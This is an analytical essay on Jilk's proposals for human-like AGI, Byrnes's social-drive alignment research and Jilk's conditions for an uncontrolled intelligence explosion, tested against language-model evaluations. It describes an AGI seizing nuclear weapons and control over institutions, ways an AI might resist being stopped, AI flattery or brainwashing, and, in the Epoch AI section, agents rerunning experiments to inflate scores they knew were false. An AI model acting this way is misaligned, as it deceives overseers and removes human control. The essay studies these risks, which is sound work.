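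Jilk describes how the AGI might help. It need not be more intelligent than people at first, because software can copy itself, keep backups and move at the speed of light. Nuclear war would threaten it too, so it would try to get control of nuclear weapons. It would also need people alive until robots could run power stations and repair computers without help, which would give it a reason to deal with biological weapons. Jilk says he does not know exactly how it would do this, but he thinks it would need some control over human behaviour and institutions, and that people may have to get used to no longer being at "the top of the pyramid".

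Once the robots were good enough, humanity would depend on the AGI's goodwill. Jilk hopes it would want to preserve people as the source of its culture, much as many people want to protect animals. He thinks this wish is strongest in people who do not need animals to survive. The comparison is not very reassuring, because humanity as a whole has treated animals much worse than conservationists would like.

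In the essay, Jilk cites his science-fiction epic as evidence that his interest was serious, and says that writing it made him think hard about how people might develop AGI and what would follow.

### Missing instincts and deranged copies

The prize organisers posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader asked why an AGI would respond to good care as a well-behaved child does. Byrnes commented that anyone who accepts Jilk's argument should next find out how human social instincts work, in enough detail to write them into source code. He thinks this is worth doing even for people who reject the rest of the essay. But he disagrees with Jilk's call to hurry, because he thinks speeding up human-like AGI would mostly be "a very bad idea".

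Another commenter argued that a small mistake in copying a human mind could be disastrous. The result might be close to human but resemble a person with severe delusions, and it could produce conspiracy theories millions of times faster. A slightly better copy might be sane enough to do useful AI research but still have an insane plan for making AI safe. Human teams can remove a deluded colleague or stop a member from seizing power, but there might be nobody who could do either to a powerful AGI.

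Familiarity with human minds helps a little, because people are fairly good at noticing severe delusions and developers could test an early version before making it more powerful. A mild flaw would be harder to catch. Many people behave well until they acquire power over others, and tests on a weak system would not show how it would behave with more power.

Byrnes also argues that whatever holds for people would hold for an AGI if it were like them in every respect. But it would almost certainly not grow up with a human body in a human community, its builders would probably copy the social instincts imperfectly, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain. Developers would therefore need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral behaviour, and nobody has one. Byrnes would like to leave out spite and the lust for power, but each change would make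 the AGI less like the minds people have experience of, and so weaken the "devil you know" argument.

One of Jilk's co-authors on the 2017 paper, almost certainly Herd, has since written that the paper's approach is not adequate even for a fairly human-like AGI. The first reason is that such an AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. The second is that people are not well aligned outside their own society, and an AGI would not share that society. He cites slavery and genocide, which involved psychopaths and false beliefs, but also ordinary people who went along because resisting would have harmed their families. The second reason undercuts the earlier assumption that most people would use unlimited power well, and it would remain a problem even if neuroscientists worked out how to reproduce human social instincts.

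### Byrnes's work on social drives

Byrnes has gone furthest in trying to supply the missing instincts. In 2024 he published a sketch of how they might work in the brain, and he spent the next year trying to apply it to AI alignment. In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, he compares that year's work to "wading through mud, waist deep".

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, focuses on two drives he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works similarly when the friend is thinking about you. He believes that in people it develops into pride, concern for one's self-image and respect for social norms.

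Byrnes thinks neither drive would be safe alone. A powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, much like the agent that Herd and colleagues feared. Approval Reward should work against this, because a system that takes pride in respecting people's wishes would not drug them against their will. But it could also lead an AGI to flatter people, or to brainwash them into admiring it. An AGI might also care about the wrong things, ignoring human suffering or worrying about the welfare of teddy bears. And human honesty may depend partly on the risk of getting caught, which would matter little to a machine far more powerful than anyone who might catch it. He tentatively thinks pride in one's own virtues can survive such an imbalance of power, but only if developers set it up correctly.

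For this reason, Byrnes currently favours what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". Its builders would give it a strong dislike of confusion, a delight in understanding, and modified social drives. He hopes these would combine into pride in being honest and clear with other people, as he thinks they did in him. The AGI would then study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explain the options to humans, who would decide what to do. Its role would be much smaller than that of Jilk's AGI, which would take control of the weapons itself. Byrnes writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but likes his other ideas even less.

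Byrnes has also encountered a version of the dilemma from *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. If developers keep updating an AGI's sense of good and bad with new examples, it will eventually face situations in which the examples reward the wrong thing. If they stop, its understanding of the world will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes has no solution, so copying human drives more accurately would still leave an important part of the problem unsolved.

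### Whether language models count

AI companies have mostly not modeled their systems on the human brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how early deep learning researchers took ideas from the brain. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013, for example, stored and replayed its experiences somewhat as the hippocampus does. By about 2020, many researchers had concluded that simple, general methods worked better. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment*, places language models in a statistical rather than a biological tradition, and argues that people should base their expectations of AGI safety much more on animal and human intelligence.

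Language models still fit the loose sense of "neuromorphic" from 2017, because they are deep neural networks. They also absorb human culture through language, which is one of the features Jilk wanted in 2022. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that they still get most of their ability by imitating people rather than by learning from rewards. This gives human analogies some basis, because a system trained to continue human writing will often produce what a person would have written.

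Language models do not fit the narrower sense that the safety argument requires. Jilk and his co-authors wanted human-like drives to come first and guide the learning of concepts. Developers of language models do roughly the reverse. They train a network on human text until it has the concepts, then train it further to shape how it uses them. A model can therefore describe affection or guilt in detail without having the drives that produce them in people, so its fluency is weak evidence that it would behave as a person would when the stakes are high.

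## Why runaway self-improvement would need human-like concepts

In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk argues that an AI could sustain an uncontrolled intelligence explosion only if it could link words with experience roughly as people do. Language models have since made it possible to test this claim, and the results weaken it. He also argues that such an AI would have to question its own values before building a successor, but this is true only of some kinds of agents.

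The paper appeared in *Superintelligence* (2017), a special issue of the Slovenian computing journal Informatica. The four guest editors, including Yampolskiy, grouped it with the papers on how superintelligence might develop and summarised its main claim in one neutral sentence. Jilk credits two anonymous reviewers with prompting many of its key qualifications.

### Two conditions for an explosion

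Jilk compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear weapon. The designers of the first bombs needed a chain reaction that kept itself going, and they had to prevent its own energy from blowing the material apart too soon. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion has two similar requirements:

1. Each system must aim to build a more intelligent successor and be able to do so without human help.
2. Each system must be able to stop people, or other AI systems, from interrupting the work.

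Meeting both conditions would not guarantee an explosion. The argument also doesn't cover a superintelligence that people build directly.

The argument depends heavily on the word "uncontrolled". If a system needs human help to improve, people can end the process by withholding that help, but they may not want to. Companies competing to build better AI could greatly improve their systems before anyone tried to stop the process, and by then the latest system might be able to resist. The earlier systems would not have needed to meet either condition.

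### Words and experience

Jilk calls the ability he has in mind a conceptual-linguistic faculty. It combines two kinds of representation: words, which are discrete symbols, and "semantic contents," which are graded, overlapping patterns that develop through seeing things and acting on them. A concept is a word and its semantic contents, linked in both directions. Seeing a dog brings the word to mind, and hearing the word brings back some of what dogs are like, even when no dog is present.

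In his main example, a person walking down a city street sees a building. The sight weakly activates the word "building" and more strongly activates "bank", because the building is a bank. "Bank" leads to "money" and "mortgage", perhaps with an image of a mortgage statement. The sight may also bring back the smell of an old marble lobby, then other places where sound echoes, then the word "echo". The person might end up thinking, in words, that they can't pay the mortgage without moving some money, or picturing themselves logging in to the bank's website to move it. Which of these happens depends on the situation and what the person wants.

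The faculty therefore allows two ways of thinking. A person can use semantic contents to simulate the results of an action, or handle words almost as objects and reason logically with little thought of what they refer to. Jilk requires only that an AI's faculty have "substantial functional similarity" to the human one, and admits that the phrase is vague. The AI does not need anything like neurons, or to use this faculty as its main way of thinking.

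Jilk thought no AI in 2017 had human-like concepts. Cyc, a large hand-built collection of facts and rules, connected symbols to one another but not to the world. Adding a face or object detector would connect a few symbols to the world, but would not capture how much real categories overlap. Deep learning came closer because its representations were graded and learned from examples. But Jilk considered its symbols "impoverished" because they did not activate one another, and because a trained network ran only from input to output, so a word could not activate the representation of what it stood for.

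### Learning what people already know

The first condition requires an AI to build its successor unaided, and the quickest way to learn how is to use what people already know. Outside people's heads, that knowledge exists mostly in words, diagrams and tools. Jilk argues that an AI without the faculty could not use these properly.

Suppose such an AI has every known equation of physics, with a full explanation of each. The speed of light appears in many of them, so the AI needs to know what light is. People could give it examples, such as the sun, lightning and fire, but it would have to generalise from them. To measure light's speed, it would have to recognise the parts of the instruments in all their variations and picture how they work together. It would also have to make sense of writing that uses the word "light" loosely, including a good deal of poetry. Its developers could program in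 the speed of light as a number, but the AI would face the same difficulty with each new concept.

An AI that could not use human knowledge would have to rediscover much of it. Jilk notes that people with modern minds needed about 100,000 years to get close to building AI. A machine would be faster, but to make better hardware it would still have to learn how objects move, make tools, find and refine minerals, and invent the transistor. It would not know in advance that it needed any of these, and it could not learn what was possible by watching people use their technology. Simulated worlds would help only a little, because they leave out much of the real world's complexity.

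Jilk concludes that this would take considerably longer than what people usually call a slow takeoff. That is a strong claim, since Bostrom uses the term for a rise to superintelligence over decades or centuries, and Jilk offers no estimate to support it. He allows that some unusual design might find a much shorter route to the knowledge it needs. But that system would lack much of what people know, and they could use the gap to stop it.

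### Anticipating human resistance

The second condition requires an AI to withstand attempts to stop it. Jilk argues that it would have to predict what people might try, and that their plans depend on human concepts. A system that only looked for statistical patterns in human behaviour would be easy to deceive. He mentions that the Allies hid their breaking of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, so an observer who studied only their actions could have missed it.

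This part of the argument is weaker, because resisting people doesn't always require understanding them. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without understanding medicine, and some computer worms have survived long campaigns to remove them. Both rely on large numbers and rapid copying. An AI that needed a few large data centres would be much easier to switch off, so Jilk's point is more convincing for large systems than for small ones that can spread.

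### Improvement in software alone

Jilk thinks self-improvement would be limited if an AI improved only its software, though this might avoid the problem of rediscovering physics. A system confined to a computer would not affect the outside world and could not obtain more computing power than people had given it. With internet access, it might take over whatever machines it could reach. Jilk thinks the damage could be "devastating" but would not threaten humanity's existence, and that the process would stop there unless people helped the AI or it manipulated them.

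Jilk moves too quickly here, because the conceptual-linguistic faculty would itself be software, and a system that kept improving its software might eventually develop it. The system could then read the human literature and deal with people, and it would already be very capable in other ways. Even if he is right that the later stages of an intelligence explosion need the faculty, the early stages might not. People might also willingly supply more computers, especially if each version of the system earned more money than the last.

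### A warning sign

If an intelligence explosion requires the conceptual-linguistic faculty, progress towards that faculty should give people some warning. Jilk expects it to develop gradually, though he does not count on this. Even a sudden breakthrough would probably produce a system that could form concepts but had not yet learned them, unless its builders had copied its concepts from a human brain. People could test the system while it learned.

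He doubts that conversation alone is a good test, because developers can build a system to pass it. He would also examine the mechanism, asking whether a picture and a word activate the same contents, whether the activation is graded and changes with context, and whether the system can read something and then apply it flexibly in the physical world. He also suggests working backwards from the two conditions by testing whether a system understands enough to build a successor and to foresee how people might stop it.

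### What language models do to the argument

In the same issue of Informatica, editor-in-chief Matjaž Gams called the Turing test "mission impossible" for even the most advanced systems. Language models now converse fluently, write software and explain the speed of light. They may have a working equivalent of Jilk's faculty, which would mean his warning sign has already appeared. Otherwise, they are using human knowledge without that faculty, and an intelligence explosion may not require it either.

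The internal workings of language models fit much of Jilk's description. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts the list according to the surrounding text, so "bank" has a different representation next to "river" than next to "mortgage". In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about other things. Words and pictures could therefore activate the same contents, which could in turn produce words. This was one of the main things Jilk had found missing in 2017.

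Language models do not fit Jilk's account of where meaning comes from. He says that semantic contents develop through perception and movement, but these models learn mostly from text, and those that also learn from images have usually not handled the objects in them. They learn from people's records of experience. Jilk could reply that this is a poor substitute for experience and that its shortcomings will become clear when a model has to act in the physical world. That may be true of a robot assembling laboratory equipment, but much AI research takes place on computers, where models already use what people have written.

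*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training so much that the fair figure was 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

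GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had probably seen the paper during training. It scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method, but still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye reasonably treat this as memorisation rather than discovery. Astra nevertheless used a human idea to improve the training of another model, which matters for Jilk's argument. He was right that human knowledge is a valuable shortcut, but if Astra lacks the conceptual-linguistic faculty he describes, that faculty isn't necessary for using such knowledge.

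The failures in the Epoch AI test don't clearly support the explanation Jilk might give, that the models are still poor researchers because they have only part of the faculty. Sol and Fable 5 both reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would raise their scores, and according to Owen and Bye, their transcripts show that they recognised the scores would be false. Their failures therefore didn't come from misunderstanding what a fair comparison was.

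METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found a similar mixture of strength and weakness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) test models on tasks whose difficulty is measured by how long people took to complete them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that required judgement: METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But within a year, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, so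 this weakness may not last.

Tests with checkable answers may also overstate research ability. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this objection to the usual evaluations, which cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. Its evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended research comes from two case studies.

None of these systems meets Jilk's first condition, because people still choose the projects and check the work. With that help, AI may still be speeding up its own development considerably. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's study of Anthropic, gives a central estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI probably accounts for most of the increase. The estimate is hard to check because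 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Language models seem to have a working equivalent of the faculty, at least for work on computers. Jilk asks for similar function and leaves the implementation open, and the models do most of what he lists. His claim that the faculty is necessary may still be true, but the faculty is much less useful as a warning sign. His abstract describes it as a sign of "imminent superintelligence", yet models showed much of it years before they could do even part of a researcher's job. His other suggestion, working backwards from the two conditions, has held up better. METR and Epoch AI are in effect doing this for the first condition when they test how much AI research a system can do by itself.

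### A self worth preserving

The second half of the paper is about what a superintelligence would think about before building its successor. Jilk first argues that it would have a concept of itself, which would not require consciousness. The system would learn to tell what its actions control from what they don't, and if that failed, it could learn the idea of a self from human writing. Its self-concept would probably give less weight to a particular body than a person's does, because software can move between machines. It would include memories, habits of thought and, above all, purposes. It could also include change over time, as when someone says they were a radical when young and became conservative in middle age.

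Building a successor would put this self at risk. Software changes in distinct versions, and a new version may not treat old data the same way. In Jilk's example of enlarging a neural network, nobody knows the right starting strengths for the new connections, so adding many units at once changes the network's behaviour unpredictably. Adding them a few at a time is safer. But in most software, small additions eventually make the design so untidy that developers prefer to start again, and Jilk expects a self-improving AI to face the same choice. The successor might then have different purposes and destroy its predecessor in pursuing them.

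Jilk argues that, because of Rice's theorem, the AI could not count on proving that its goals would survive self-improvement. Sealing off the part of the program that states its goal would not help much, because changes elsewhere could still alter what the goal means in practice, as in representation drift. A superintelligence must therefore either stop improving itself or accept some risk to its goals.

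That much is plausible, and small risks add up. If each successor has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the chance that the original goals survive 20 successors is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, or about 36 per cent.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make the first system safe and rely on it to keep its successors safe.

Jilk argues that to decide how much risk to accept, the AI must work out which of its purposes matter most. It will have no internal guidance on this, because any such guidance would already be part of its purposes. It will therefore have to think beyond them and question its own values. It might decide not to build the successor, or even turn against some of its basic drives, as people sometimes do. He finds this more comforting than the usual picture of a machine that pursues one goal without limit.

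But guidance that is part of an agent's purposes is still guidance. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of whatever it values if it builds no successor. If it builds one, there is a 95 per cent chance that the successor will share its goal and achieve 100 units, and a 5 per cent chance that it will achieve nothing. The expected value of building is:

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95.

Since 95 is more than 10, the agent builds the successor. It has weighed the risk without asking whether its goal is a good one. It would make the same choice at any chance of success above 10 per cent, or above 1 per cent if a rival's AI were about to take over and waiting were worth only 1 unit. The agent can also assess partial changes without special reflection, by scoring a slightly different successor on how much of the original goal it would achieve.

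Jilk could answer that this agent has an exact formula for what it wants, and that a real one might not. For example, an AI might have learned to care about people's health and their freedom, but not how to weigh one against the other. If a proposed successor would be much better at preventing disease but somewhat quicker to override people's choices, the AI could not simply calculate whether to build it. It would have to decide what it cares about, and in doing so it may change its mind. Jilk anticipates part of this answer when he says that purposes held as concepts are "inherently subject to variation". Language models may be more like this AI than the first agent, since their developers do not give them a single formula to maximise when they act.

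The answer works only for agents whose goals are unsettled in this way, and having human-like concepts does not make an agent's goals unsettled. Jilk allows that a superintelligence might consult its conceptual-linguistic faculty and then ignore the result. A paperclip maximiser with that faculty could understand why people think its goal is worthless and use that understanding to predict how they would try to stop it. An agent with unsettled goals would have more reason to reconsider them, but its reasoning could just as easily lead it to stop caring about people as to start.
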